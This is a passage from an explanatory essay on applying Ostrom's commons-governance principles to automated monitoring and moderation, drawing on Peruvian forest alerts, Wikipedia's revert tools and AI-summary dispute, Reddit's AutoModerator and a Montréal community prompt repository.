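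Two results still suggest that the programme helped. In the half of the communities that had been losing the most forest, the estimated reduction in forest loss in the first year was 22 hectares, with an interval from 46.3 hectares less loss to 2.3 hectares more. The other half had little loss to prevent. When Slough and colleagues pooled Peru with the other five countries, the average effect was smaller than in Peru but clearly different from zero.

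The weaker result in the second year may be due to a Peruvian state campaign against coca growing that year, rather than to monitors losing interest. The campaign seems to have reduced clearing in the worst-affected communities without the programme, which would have made the programme look less effective by comparison. Slough and colleagues found no sign that loggers had moved to nearby land, but that estimate was imprecise too.

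### What happened to the volunteer patrols

The researchers had expected the alerts to make people more aware of deforestation and more willing to act together against it. Their survey of 742 households, a year after the programme began, found that people in communities with monitors were less willing to act together. They offered 0.27 standard deviations less money for patrols and were less likely, by 0.33 standard deviations, to rely on assemblies or patrols for information about the forest. They ranked deforestation about as high among their community's problems as people elsewhere did.

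The survey reached only 63 of the 76 communities. In a stricter comparison of 44 communities, the fall in the money offered was 0.22 and was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while the other result hardly changed.

Slough and colleagues explain the decline as a change in who did the work. Before the programme, villagers were supposed to patrol without pay, and many left it to others. Afterwards they had monitors for the job, and 91% of villagers could name at least one. The share of people who considered the monitors responsible for the forest was 22.5 percentage points higher than in communities without the programme. Attendance at village assemblies did not fall, and people did not become more tolerant of forest clearing, so villagers seem to have handed over patrolling without withdrawing from village life.

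This can be a sensible division of labour. The number of reports the monitors made each month also doubled over the first year, although they did not walk further or more often, which suggests that they had learned where to look. But only three people now had this skill, and the others had become less willing to contribute. If the pay stopped, the village could have fewer people ready to patrol than before the programme began. The survey cannot show whether this would happen, because the monitors were still working at the time.

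The trial also cannot show how much the satellites contributed, because communities with the programme received alerts, training, phones and pay together, and the others received none of them. Three people paid to walk through the forest every month might have discouraged loggers even without alerts. To separate these explanations, some communities would have to receive only the alerts and others only the paid patrols.

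A study of the alerts alone suggests that they achieve little unless somebody uses them. *Near Real-Time Forest Monitoring Can Decrease Deforestation*, by Moffette, Alix-Garcia and colleagues, examined forest in 22 tropical countries before and after the alert system used in Peru became freely available. Its availability did not significantly change deforestation. In African forests where somebody had subscribed to alerts, the probability of deforestation fell by 18% compared with earlier years. According to a University of Maryland summary of the study, there was no robust effect in Asia or South America, even with subscribers. Because people chose which forests to follow, some of the African improvement could be due to other protection that those forests were receiving.

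### Flagging edits on Wikipedia

In Peru, the alerts and new monitors were introduced at the same time. Wikipedia volunteers were already checking one another's edits before the software was introduced, so researchers could study the effect of its warnings more directly.

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. A machine-learning model gave each edit a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be damaging. If the score passed the threshold for "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging", a coloured mark appeared beside the edit in the list that volunteers check. A person then decided whether to undo, or "revert", the edit.

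Edits that score just above a threshold should be almost the same quality as those just below it. If people revert the higher-scoring edits far more often, the mark is probably the cause. The researchers therefore compared edits within 0.03 of each threshold, adjusting for the gradual rise in reverts as scores increase. The table gives their estimates for English Wikipedia.

| Who made the edit | Reverted just below "maybe" | Reverted just above "maybe" | Reverted just below "likely" | Reverted just above "likely" |
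|---|---|---|---|---|
| All editors | About 6% | About 17% | About 25% | About 47% |
| Unregistered editors | 13.5% | 19.2% | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Registered editors | 4.6% | 14.3% | 15.5% | 44.5% |

The first mark roughly tripled the chance of a revert, and the second nearly doubled it. The third raised the chance only from about 73% to 80%, because people reverted most of those edits even without it.

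Unregistered editors appear in the list under an internet address instead of a name, and volunteers tend to distrust them. Below the "likely" threshold, their edits were 18 percentage points more likely to be reverted than registered editors' edits with similar scores. Above it, the gap was less than 6 points. The marks drew attention to poor edits by people whom volunteers would otherwise have trusted. Both groups had more of their edits reverted above the threshold, but the gap narrowed because the increase was larger for registered editors.

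Another comparison gave the opposite result. Registered editors without a profile page are often newcomers. At the "maybe" threshold, the mark raised their revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1%, while the rate for editors with a profile page rose only from 4.0% to 7.4%, so the gap grew from 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points. The model was somewhat biased against both unregistered editors and editors without a profile page. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that volunteers had been so suspicious of unregistered editors that even a biased model made their treatment fairer, but had not been especially suspicious of editors without profile pages.

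To judge whether reverts were justified, the researchers counted how often a third person restored the edit. For unregistered editors, the "likely" mark reduced this share from 3.08% of reverts to 2.81%, and the "very likely" mark reduced it from 3.33% to 2.92%. The marks therefore don't seem to have made volunteers careless, but the check is limited because a newcomer's edit can be unfairly reverted without anybody else noticing.

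This monitor was unusually accountable. Volunteers had labelled many of the examples used to train the model, without seeing who had made each edit. The thresholds changed over time, partly in response to feedback from the language communities, and each volunteer could choose whether to see the marks and which colours to display. But accountability cannot explain the jump in reverts, because the same volunteers had the same control over the tool on both sides of every threshold. The jump shows how strongly people respond to a signal from software, even when it separates two practically identical edits. TeBlunthuis and colleagues question whether sharp thresholds are fair, and point to another tool that lists edits in order of risk.

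The study could not establish how the system affected the group's capacity, including whether volunteers reverted more or fewer edits overall after it was introduced and whether they became worse at noticing damage that the model missed.

### Who controls the data

Anyone can look up a Wikipedia edit and see who reverted it, but whoever holds pictures of a forest can decide who else sees them. That choice affects both deterrence and assurance, and it can put people at risk.

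*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes camera traps that send real-time alerts using AI models that a conservation organisation can run on its own computers. The organisation can then decide who receives the alerts, what kinds of sighting trigger them and how long to keep the images. But cameras meant to catch poachers can also record residents collecting firewood. Storing the images locally gives residents little protection if the organisation answers to the park authorities rather than to them.

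Argyriou and colleagues describe a 2014 workshop where 34 members of a community network in Cambodia's Prey Lang forest decided what data to record and agreed that the community would own all of it. Patrols photographed illegal logging with an app that also stored the location. Their quarterly reports won international prizes and carried more weight with officials and journalists than spoken accounts had. The publicity also made the network a target. By 2020 the government had banned its patrols, and the sanctuary has had the highest deforestation rates in the country. The app still worked and the community still owned the evidence, but it had less and less influence on what happened in the forest.

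Karen communities in Myanmar learned from the Cambodian network when they designed their own app in 2024. Representatives of 35 villages share control of the system with the Karen National Union and its forestry department, and they plan a community board to review how the data is used. Argyriou and colleagues base their report on the experience of the organisations that run these projects. Their questionnaire had eight respondents and they studied no comparison communities, so the report is better evidence of how communities arrange ownership than of whether such ownership protects forests.

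The Associated Press article *Suriname’s Saamaka tribe turns to mapping and documenting* (2026) reports that Saamaka communities use satellite images, GPS maps and patrols to track loggers and miners on their land. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) mentions Indigenous groups in the Brazilian Amazon that use drones and AI against invasions. Neither measures how much forest these efforts have saved.

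Some systems serve people outside the community. *A Two-Stage Cascade for Near-Real-Time Forest Anomaly Detection* (2026) presents software that finds forest clearing in satellite radar data, partly to supply evidence to outside auditors of carbon-credit schemes. In October 2025, the developers visited places in Malawi that the software had flagged and confirmed that people were cutting trees there. Because they visited only flagged places, they could not tell how much clearing the software had missed. The auditors need an accurate count of the hectares lost, while the villagers need to know quickly where the clearing is and whether they can challenge a mistake. The same software could meet both needs, but only if somebody sends the alerts to the village.

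A community that controls its data must still decide whether members have to share information with one another. In *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior*, Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues (2020) compared compulsory sharing with two voluntary arrangements in a laboratory game. They found that voluntary sharing could lead people to take less on average. This is weak evidence for a real forest, where the people with most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer information, but it suggests that forcing people to share more is not always better.

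### Accountability compared with accuracy

The accuracy of monitoring alone is a poor predictor of its results. The satellite alerts had no measurable effect in South America when they were merely available, but forest loss probably fell in Peruvian villages that received the alerts along with trained and paid monitors. This difference fits Ostrom's principle, because the monitors answered to people who could act on what they found, but paying the monitors could explain it just as well.

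Accountability alone is no better a guide. Prey Lang's monitors answered to their own community, but their government stopped them from patrolling. The programme in Ceará was meant to use local monitors and share their findings with residents, but little monitoring took place. On Wikipedia, a mark beside an edit greatly changed what volunteers did, although nobody's accountability had changed.

In the deterrence condition, accuracy raises the chance of detecting an offence and lowers the chance of punishing an innocent person. Accountability mainly affects whether anyone responds and whether other users find out. The evidence supports the claim that once a tool is reasonably accurate, improving the response is likely to achieve more than improving the detector. It does not support ranking accountability above accuracy in general, because a failure in either can cancel the benefit of the other.

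A direct test would vary whom the monitors report to while keeping the detection method the same. The Chinese trial came closest. It separately varied whether residents and the government received the findings, but Purohit's brief does not compare the results for the two audiences.

Accountability was an even weaker guide to group capacity. The Peruvian monitors fit Ostrom's description almost exactly, yet people became less willing to contribute to patrols, which the fourth principle would not have led anyone to expect. In Alanya, each fisher monitored the others while fishing, and in Jylachitti the households paid their guards themselves. In Peru, three people did the monitoring and the money came from abroad. Rainforest Foundation US puts the cost at about $1 per acre per year, or roughly $16,000 a year for a community of average size. If the foundation left, the villagers would each have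 to pay about $33 a year to keep the programme going, after becoming less willing to pay for patrols.

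## Sanctions and disputes when enforcement is automated

In the Peruvian villages, software found the cleared patches and the village assembly decided what to do about them. On many websites, software both detects a broken rule and removes the post or blocks the account before anyone has looked. Ostrom's fifth principle recommends penalties that start mild and grow with the offence, and the sixth recommends quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. Automation makes these two principles depend on each other more, because somebody has to lift the penalties that software imposes by mistake.

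### Why the first penalty should be mild

A mild first penalty allows for honest mistakes as well as hardship, since a farmer who took water out of turn may have misread the schedule. It also keeps the offender in the group. If five irrigators maintain a canal and expel one, each of the others has a quarter more digging to do. The penalty still works as a warning, because the farmer now knows that the neighbours are watching. Harsher penalties are for people who keep breaking the rules. The learned planner in the flower game similarly cut players off for a few rounds and then readmitted them.

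Cox and colleagues cite three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra whose rules all included graduated sanctions. Only the community that strictly enforced them managed its forest well. Software should be good at strict enforcement, since it applies a rule every time.

### Talk, fines and self-chosen rules

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested talk and penalties separately and together in laboratory games. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) summarised the results of this line of research, including an experiment in which players chose their own penalties.

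Each round, players divided their tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return fell as the group put more into it. In some versions, a player could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. The table covers games in which each player had 25 tokens a round.

| What players could do | Earnings, as a share of the maximum | Earnings after fees and fines | Defection rate |
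|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | No fines | No agreement |
| Talk before every round | 62% | No fines | 13% |
| Fine one another without talking | 39% | Gains wiped out | No agreement |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% | 69% | Not reported |
| Choose their own rules and fines: four groups that agreed | 93% | Not reported | 4% |
| Choose their own rules and fines: two groups that did not agree | 56% | Not reported | 42% |

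Players who could fine one another but not talk mostly fined the heaviest users, though some fines looked like revenge by people who had been fined. Talking worked even though players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell who had broken a promise. They scolded the unknown culprit, and a remark like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough. When players had only 10 tokens, which made cheating less tempting, talk alone raised earnings from 37% of the maximum to nearly 100%.

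The best result, 93%, comes from only four groups. Their members had all played before, and groups that reach agreement may be more cooperative to begin with. The case for fines is also weaker once costs are included, because the groups that reached 85% then earned only slightly more than groups that just kept talking (69% against 62%).

With an automated enforcer, nobody would have to pay a fee to punish someone, and the person punished would have no neighbour to take revenge on. But a group that installs one without first discussing its rules has penalties without an agreement, and the players gained nothing from that combination.

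### What false alarms do to a ban

Suppose 1,000 members of a forum each post one comment, and 20 of the comments break a rule. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 67 comments in total, of which only 18 (27%) break a rule. If every flag leads to an instant ban, the forum expels 49 innocent members along with the 18 offenders.

Most of the flags are wrong because violations are rare. If 200 of the 1,000 comments broke the rule, the same detector would flag 180 comments correctly and 40 wrongly.

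Now suppose the first flag brings only a warning. The same people post again a month later, and the same 20 break the rule. If the detector's errors are random, it will have flagged about 16 offenders and two or three innocent people both times. A penalty for the second flag would then fall on an actual offender about 87% of the time, but waiting for that flag allows another month of offences.

But errors often affect the same people repeatedly. A detector that misreads a dialect will flag the same person every month. In the worst case, all 49 innocent people get a second flag, and the rising scale of penalties moves them towards a ban along with the offenders. A person has to look at the case to prevent this. If it takes a minute to judge a comment, checking the 67 flags takes just over an hour, compared with almost 17 hours for all 1,000 comments. A forum can therefore check every flag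 before imposing a serious penalty and still save most of the work.

### Rejected newcomers on Wikipedia

English Wikipedia has long used graduated sanctions for bad edits. *Etiquette in Wikipedia* (Faulkner, Walling and Pinchuk, 2012) describes how they work in Huggle, a program that helps volunteers find and undo damage quickly. When a volunteer reverts an edit, Huggle also posts a warning on the editor's talk page. The warnings become sterner with each revert, and the last one threatens a block.

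Many well-meaning newcomers to Wikipedia did not stay under such a system, although the fifth principle suggests that they would. The number of active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) looked for the cause in what happened to newcomers. They had five people judge the first edits of newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates, to separate vandals from those trying to help.

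The share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% in early 2006 to 18.2% a year later. Over the same year, the share still editing at least two months after they started fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it did not recover. The proportion of newcomers who meant well stayed at roughly 80% from 2006 onwards, so worse newcomers do not explain these changes.

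Rejection by a tool seemed to discourage people more than rejection by hand. Among 100,000 newcomers, including vandals, rejection by a tool roughly halved the odds that they stayed, beyond the effect of the revert itself. The estimate for well-meaning newcomers was much larger but very imprecise, with a 95% interval from almost no extra effect to a 99% reduction in the odds. Part of the difference could also be due to the quality of the edits, if volunteers used the tools on worse ones.

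On Wikipedia, an editor whose change is undone customarily raises it on the article's talk page, and the person who undid it answers. Halfaker and colleagues counted how often experienced editors answered newcomers within a week, which is the study's most useful evidence for the sixth principle.

| How the experienced editor undid the change | Newcomers who got an answer |
|---|---|
| By hand | 56% in 2010, down from 67% in 2005 |
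| With Twinkle, which adds buttons to the ordinary page | 53% |
| With Rollback, a button that also works inside other tools | About 30% |
| With Huggle, which presents suspect edits in a queue | 7% |

After an automated revert, 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion, but the main bots could not reply. Twinkle users replied almost as often as people working by hand, so using software does not have to prevent discussion. A queue built for speed may discourage replies, or it may attract volunteers who would rather not talk. The first penalty was formally mild, but many newcomers had nobody to discuss it with.

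### Rules that became harder to change

Newcomers who objected to the rules also had less chance of changing them. In 2005, Wikipedia introduced a formal process for proposing new policies. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposals that year (12%) and 24 of 348 the next (7%). By 2011 there were only 16 proposals. Edits to existing policy pages became more likely to be undone over time, especially when newcomers made them.

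People wrote more essays instead, which are pages of advice that nobody has to follow. Newer editors had more success with essays, but these did not bind the bots or the people using Huggle. In Ostrom's terms, newcomers were losing influence at the collective-choice level while software enforced the operational rules more efficiently. Some of this loss of influence would happen in any maturing institution, since the most obvious rules get written first.

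The outcome for the resource was good. Vandalism stayed visible for less time, and Halfaker and colleagues accept that without the tools, volunteers would have had much more work and quality would probably have suffered. But the group became less able to replace its members and revise its rules.

### Would Wikipedia have declined anyway?

Reverts on a newcomer's first day can explain only part of the fall in retention. They affected an extra 12% of well-meaning newcomers, about a quarter of whom would otherwise have stayed. Even if that entire quarter left because of the revert, retention would have dropped by about three percentage points, but it dropped by 14. Deleted articles and later rejections could account for some of the rest. The tools were also only beginning to spread at that point. Their share of reverts against well-meaning newcomers rose from zero in 2006 to 40% in 2010.

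Standards were rising for other reasons too. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales urged editors in 2006 to put quality before quantity, and a libel scandal had led to stricter rules on writing about living people. Other researchers argued that there was less left to write. Halfaker and colleagues reply that fewer than 0.4% of articles had reached "good" quality, although newcomers may find it harder to improve a mediocre article than to start a missing one.

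The strongest reason to doubt that automation was the main cause is a replication. In *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill studied more than 700 wikis on Wikia, a site that hosts many fan communities. The average wiki there also grew and then declined. Newcomers whose edits were rejected were less likely to stay, and rules became harder for newer members to change. But software rejections were extremely rare on Wikia, so this pattern can occur without them.

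The Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) argues that Facebook or smartphones are also unlikely to have caused the decline, because the wikis started in different years and declined at similar ages. It adds that no existing research, including the Collective's own, explains the life cycle satisfactorily. The replication supports the link between rejection and leaving, but could not test whether tools make rejection worse.

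### Gentler warnings and human replies

If rejection drives people away, softer treatment should keep more of them. Faulkner and colleagues tested this in late 2011 by having Huggle randomly vary the wording of first warnings. Recipients got the standard text, a shorter message, a friendlier one that assumed good faith, or one that was both shorter and friendlier. Among people with at least five earlier edits, those who got either short version kept up more of their editing over the next three days. The result for the message that was only friendlier is unclear because its reported error and p-value do not match.

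The experiment is weak support for mild penalties. Each comparison had only 64 to 70 people, and the researchers chose the three-day window partly because it often showed the largest effect. They also excluded anyone administrators later blocked. The experiment varied the tone of the warning but kept the same penalty, a reverted edit.

A reply from a person has a small effect as well. English Wikipedia now assigns every new account a volunteer mentor. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) compared newcomers whose first question got an answer with similar newcomers who got none, in a sample of 34,073 people. Of those who got an answer, 22% edited an article in the following two weeks, compared with an estimated 20% without one. The gain was 3.4 percentage points for questions about rules and norms, but people who did not know what to work on showed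 no detectable gain.

The overall estimate is about half as large when follow-up starts at the same moment for both groups, and mentors may have answered newcomers who were more promising in ways the data do not capture. Still, the pattern fits the sixth principle, which would suggest that an explanation helps most when someone is unsure what the rule requires.

### Who sets an automatic moderator

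Reddit's AutoModerator follows rules that each forum's volunteer moderators write. A rule might remove every comment containing a certain phrase, or hold posts from new accounts until a moderator approves them. The program runs at all hours and handles the obvious cases, which frees moderators for harder ones. But someone still has to maintain the rules and undo mistakes, such as when a filter for a slur catches a comment that quotes the slur to report abuse.

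A forum's volunteer moderators decide whether AutoModerator gives a reason when it removes a comment or removes it silently. Users who notice a removal can object by writing to the moderators. Members usually cannot see the filters, partly because people would use them to evade detection, and they do not normally elect the moderators. AutoModerator is therefore much less accountable to a forum's members than to its moderators.

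Wikipedia has a newer program with almost the same name, Automoderator, which undoes an edit when a machine-learning model gives it a high enough risk score. Each language edition decides whether to use it, and local administrators can change its settings and messages or switch it off. Editors can check a dashboard that includes an estimate of its false alarms. A planning page on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers track their work, proposed letting anyone see the settings and follow changes to them, but letting only administrators edit them. It also suggested that larger editions might require a discussion before any change.

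In that discussion, members would have to choose between catching more violations and wrongly flagging fewer people. The planning page describes a high setting that catches the most vandalism but causes more false alarms. In the forum example, a cautious setting might catch 60% of violations and wrongly flag 0.5% of other comments, giving 12 correct flags and about five wrong ones. Compared with the original detector, the forum would let six more offences through and spare 44 innocent people. Members have reason to want a say in whether that is a good exchange, because an accuracy score can't settle it.

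Language models let moderators write rules in ordinary English, such as "criticise the argument, not the person". A model can also distinguish an insult from a comment that quotes one. But when violations are rare, a large share of flags can still be wrong even if the model makes few mistakes. If the share of acceptable comments wrongly flagged fell from 5% to 1%, about 10 of the 28 flags would still be mistakes.

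Moderators would also give up some control. They can read a keyword filter to see why it removed a comment, but a language model's stated reason may not be what produced its decision. A supplier's update could make enforcement stricter even if nobody in the group changed a rule. There is little evidence about how forums fare over time when language models moderate them. A high match with past human decisions would not show that a forum will fare well, because members might still find the penalties unfair, and the human moderators might get worse at judging the kinds of cases they no longer see.

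### Appeals

Without an accessible way to settle disputes, a conflict over a shared resource can escalate. Cox and colleagues describe Chilika Lake in India, where traditional fishing communities and newcomers to fishing competed for access during the 1990s. Four people were shot when the conflict turned violent in 1999. The irrigation communities of northern New Mexico took disputes with one another to outside courts, and some of the agreements they reached over a century ago are still the basis for sharing water.

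Easy appeals also let a group use milder penalties. In the lake example, where a cheater gains 10 fish, the penalty had to be 25 fish when offenders had a 60% chance of being penalized and innocent users a 20% chance. Suppose appeals overturn three-quarters of the wrongful penalties and none of the deserved ones. Innocent users' chance of being penalized then falls to 5%, and a penalty of about 18 fish is enough.

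There is little evidence on AI that decides appeals or settles disputes between members of a self-governing group. The closest is from experiments with AI mediators, but no participant in them was accused of wrongdoing or lost access to a resource. A mediator can look for wording that both sides will accept, but deciding an appeal usually requires establishing what happened, such as whether the farmer opened the gate or the sensor failed.

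Using the same model to decide both the penalty and the appeal would be a poor design, because it is likely to misread the comment the same way again. A different model might catch some of those errors, but models trained on similar text can share a bias. AI could more safely help a human reviewer by collecting the comment, the rule and the earlier warnings on one page. This would save the reviewer time, and the shortage of human attention is the main constraint. About a quarter of the questions that newcomers send to Wikipedia's mentors never get an answer, and a right to appeal would be useless if appeals went unread.

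An appeals system also helps only the people who use it. If half of the 49 wrongly banned forum members leave without complaining, the moderators will see about 25 complaints and may conclude that the detector makes half as many wrongful bans as it does. Newcomers are probably the least likely to complain, because they do not know the procedure and have little invested in the forum. Checking a random sample of penalties would reveal errors that appeals miss.

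### Groups that would rather talk

A small part of the literature Cox and colleagues reviewed argues that strong social ties make formal sanctions unnecessary, and that groups should not substitute sanctions for those ties. The main example is the villagers in Nkayi, who preferred negotiating to punishing.

The laboratory results partly support the idea that sanctions are needless. Strangers who could talk nearly eliminated overuse when the temptation was small, and fines without talk did not help. But when players had more tokens, groups that only talked missed out on more than a third of the possible earnings, and groups that added fines of their own choosing did best. The forests in Maharashtra are also evidence against this idea, though close ties might explain both the strict enforcement and the healthy forests there.

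Wikipedia cannot rely on social ties as a village can, because most newcomers know nobody, and it needs a quick way to remove vandalism. The second half of the objection fits better, because a conversation about a rejected edit is one of the few chances for a newcomer to meet an established member and begin to form ties. Huggle's users mostly skip that conversation. But Wikia's communities declined with hardly any such tools, so preserving the conversation might not have prevented Wikipedia's decline.

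Informal settlement can also harm people, as it did the poor woman at the Zimbabwean water point. Software would have charged her and the leading family's relatives the same fees, which would have ended the favouritism but left the fees unaffordable for her. A close-knit irrigation association could have its sensor send the first alert privately to the farmer, and leave any penalty to a meeting where the farmer can explain. It would need to record who was excused, so that members could see whether it was always the same family.

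## Outside authorities: who controls the tool and whether decisions count

Suppose an irrigation association uses sensors that alert farmers privately. It loses that arrangement if the supplier changes the software or the government puts a ministry in charge of violations. Under Ostrom's seventh principle, outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Under the eighth, small groups within a larger system are organized in layers. One village might decide who cleans its ditch, while a federation of villages decides how much water each ditch receives.

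### Depending on a supplier

Garrido-Merchán's version of the seventh principle concerns governments, but there is good reason to extend it to companies. Garrido-Merchán draws on Lessig's argument that software regulates people much as law does, and therefore treats granting or withholding access to a model as a form of governance. A supplier can also change a village's rules with an update, even if it has no wish to interfere with them.

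The more it would cost a group to leave its supplier, the more the supplier can impose. Suppose an association pays $2,000 a year for an AI allocator, and switching to an equally priced rival would cost $5,000 in new sensors and training. If the association plans five years ahead, its supplier can raise the price by almost $1,000 a year before leaving would save the association money. The supplier can also refuse to change a setting the members dislike, unless the change is worth that much to them.

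Frey and colleagues acknowledge that competition can restrain the owners of online communities when members can easily start a new community or move to another. In the cases they studied, this worked to varying degrees. A group can leave a tool more easily if it keeps its own records, uses a model it can run itself and occasionally works without the tool.

### The dispute over Wikipedia's AI summaries

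The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia and develops its software, has similar power over the volunteers who write the encyclopedia. On 2 June 2025, its web team announced a trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles. According to Engadget's *Wikipedia cancels plan to test AI summaries after editors skewer the idea*, the Foundation planned to offer them to about 10% of mobile site visitors for two weeks. Those visitors could choose whether to open them. The summaries came from Aya, an open-weight model made by Cohere.

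The Foundation wanted to help readers who find articles too difficult. Volunteers already write simpler versions by hand, but only in a few languages, and this duplicates work they have already done. The Foundation's MediaWiki project page, *Simple Article Summaries*, describes earlier tests. In December 2024, people with an experimental browser extension opened a summary on 8% of the page views that offered one. Asked whether the summary was useful, they gave 101 responses, three-quarters of them positive. These people had installed the extension and then chosen to open a summary, so they were probably more receptive than most readers.

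Many editors objected strongly. Some pointed to inaccuracies in the sample summary of the dopamine article. Others noted that articles already open with a summary written by people. One editor, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*, predicted "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation. Editors also complained that the Foundation had left them out of the planning. The Foundation had cited an earlier discussion, but one editor found that the only participant was a Foundation employee.

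The Foundation had consulted some editors in person at a 2024 session of Wikimania, the annual Wikimedia conference. Participants thought such features had potential but wanted editors to have some control over machine-generated text. The project page also promised surveys in four languages about how to add, remove and check summaries. Those questions mainly concern how to run the feature, but the editors who objected wanted a say in whether it should exist, which is a matter for the collective-choice level.

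The team put the project on hold after 11 days of discussion, according to *Happy 7 millionth!* (Soni, Robertsky and colleagues, 2025) in the editors' newspaper, The Signpost. Some early news reports said the mobile test was already running, but it never started, and Engadget corrected its story. A Foundation manager conceded that "we could have done a better job introducing this idea" (*“Yuck”: Wikipedia pauses AI summaries after editor revolt*, 2025). The Foundation said it had no plans for a summary feature without editors' involvement.

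Editors then opened a formal discussion of the community's position on the Foundation's AI development. The Signpost (2025) reported that an advisory council made nine recommendations in October on improving product updates and community trust, but did not link them to the summaries. Neither step gave editors a veto. The Signpost (2026) reported that the Foundation had disbanded its Community Tech team, which built tools for editors. In response, more than 800 editors pledged to stop editing if the staff's union called a strike.

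The seventh principle would predict trouble when a host adds text to articles that volunteers normally control, as happened here. Poor summaries are a simpler explanation, since editors would probably have objected to inaccurate text whoever introduced it. But accuracy was not the only issue. One editor quoted in *Wikimedia Foundation's plans to introduce AI-generated article summaries to Wikipedia* agreed that technical articles are too hard to understand and had found AI summaries useful elsewhere, but wanted editors to approve each summary before readers saw it.

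Wikipedia editors do use AI when they control it. Bjork-James (2026), in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how one editor, Tilman Bayer, asked GPT-5 to look for errors in each day's featured article. It suggested 56 in a month, and Bayer confirmed 38. The other 18 did little damage because a person checked them before changing anything.

The dispute left the resource unchanged, so readers who struggle with difficult articles got no new help. The editors organised quickly to defend their authority. They had influence because the Foundation depends on their unpaid work. Most users of a company's software have less influence over it.

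### A city AI with community-written prompts

A group that cannot build its own model may still be able to govern the instructions given to the model it uses. In *Prompt Commons*, Mushkani (2025) proposes that residents write, review and revise the prompts for a city's AI in a shared repository. Community organisations in Montréal, including disability, immigrant and seniors' groups, helped collect 443 prompts describing urban scenes and values. Paraphrasing and similar methods expanded these to 3,317.

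Mushkani compared three ways of running the repository. In the open regime, anyone with a verified account could add prompts, and moderators removed only spam and unsafe material. In the curated regime, maintainers applied quotas for different groups and topics and checked each prompt against a public list of requirements. The veto regime also gave organisations representing minorities the right to flag harmful outputs. The prompt that produced the output was then quarantined until someone reviewed it, and its author could appeal.

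A language model used these prompts to choose among left-leaning, right-leaning and compromise options in disputes about transport and public space. For comparison, it also used a strongly opinionated prompt written by one person. Reviewers from six groups rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. Mushkani separately estimated how quickly each regime would deal with harmful outputs, using 50 invented incidents per regime.

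| Prompts | Compromise chosen | Average satisfaction | Average time to fix a harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author | 24% | 4.35 | Not tested |
| Open | 48–52% | Not reported | 30.5 hours |
| Curated | 48–52% | 4.92 | 11.8 hours |
| Curated with veto | 48–52% | 5.48 | 5.6 hours |

The rise in compromise answers is weak evidence about governance, because the three regimes scored about the same and even a random prompt from the open collection did as well as a curated one. The study did not test a careful, balanced prompt by a single author, which might have produced just as many compromises. The opinionated prompt was not biased overall, since it led to left-leaning and right-leaning choices equally often (38% each), so the shared prompts mainly made the model less decisive.

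Satisfaction is better evidence for community control. Curation also more than halved the inequality between the groups' average ratings, from a Gini coefficient of 0.096 to 0.043. But Mushkani describes the satisfaction measure as lightweight. He used only one model and calls for replication with others. The repair times come from a synthetic log, so they cannot show how quickly real volunteers would respond. The veto's advantage may also be partly built in, because that regime withdraws a prompt as soon as somebody flags it.

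Mushkani's rules for a working system cover all eight of Ostrom's principles. Under the seventh, the city would recognise the repository as "an advisory asset", which would leave officials free to ignore it. Under the eighth, neighbourhood collections would feed a citywide one. The pilot tested neither arrangement.

Contributors would have one way to pressure the city, which Mushkani calls a prompt strike. They could temporarily withdraw their prompts to protest misuse, which would make the AI perform worse. As with Wikipedia's editors, this works only if the authority needs what the group provides and can't quickly replace it.

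### Control over data and models

Even a well-run prompt repository depends on a model that somebody else can change. Other proposals would give communities control over more of the system.

*A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) turns each principle into questions for people who manage data together. Its eighth principle covers two arrangements: separate data commons that can work with one another, and a large one divided into smaller parts that each suit a narrower purpose. Its question for the seventh is how far a community's decisions comply with data protection law. This is nearly the reverse of Ostrom's principle, under which the authorities should respect the community's rules. A community needs both legal compliance and this respect, because a data cooperative that breaks the law will soon lose its independence.

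Garrido-Merchán extends the idea to models and computing power. In the BigScience project, researchers trained an openly licensed language model on a publicly funded supercomputer. In federated learning, each organisation trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and contributes only the resulting changes to the model. Several irrigation districts could build a forecasting model this way without sharing their members' water records.

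The table shows what a group gains at each level and who could still overrule it.

| What the group governs | What it can decide | Who can still change or stop the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The instructions the AI receives | The model's supplier and the city |
| Data | Who may use the records, and for what | Whoever trains and runs the model |
| A copy of the model | Which version to run, and when to replace it | Whoever provides the computers |
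| Computing power | Who gets time on the machines | Funders and lawmakers |

Control at the lower levels of the table takes more money and expertise. A small association may reasonably decide that it is enough to own its records and be able to change suppliers. These frameworks help a group find gaps in its arrangements, but they do not compare outcomes between groups that filled the gaps and groups that did not.

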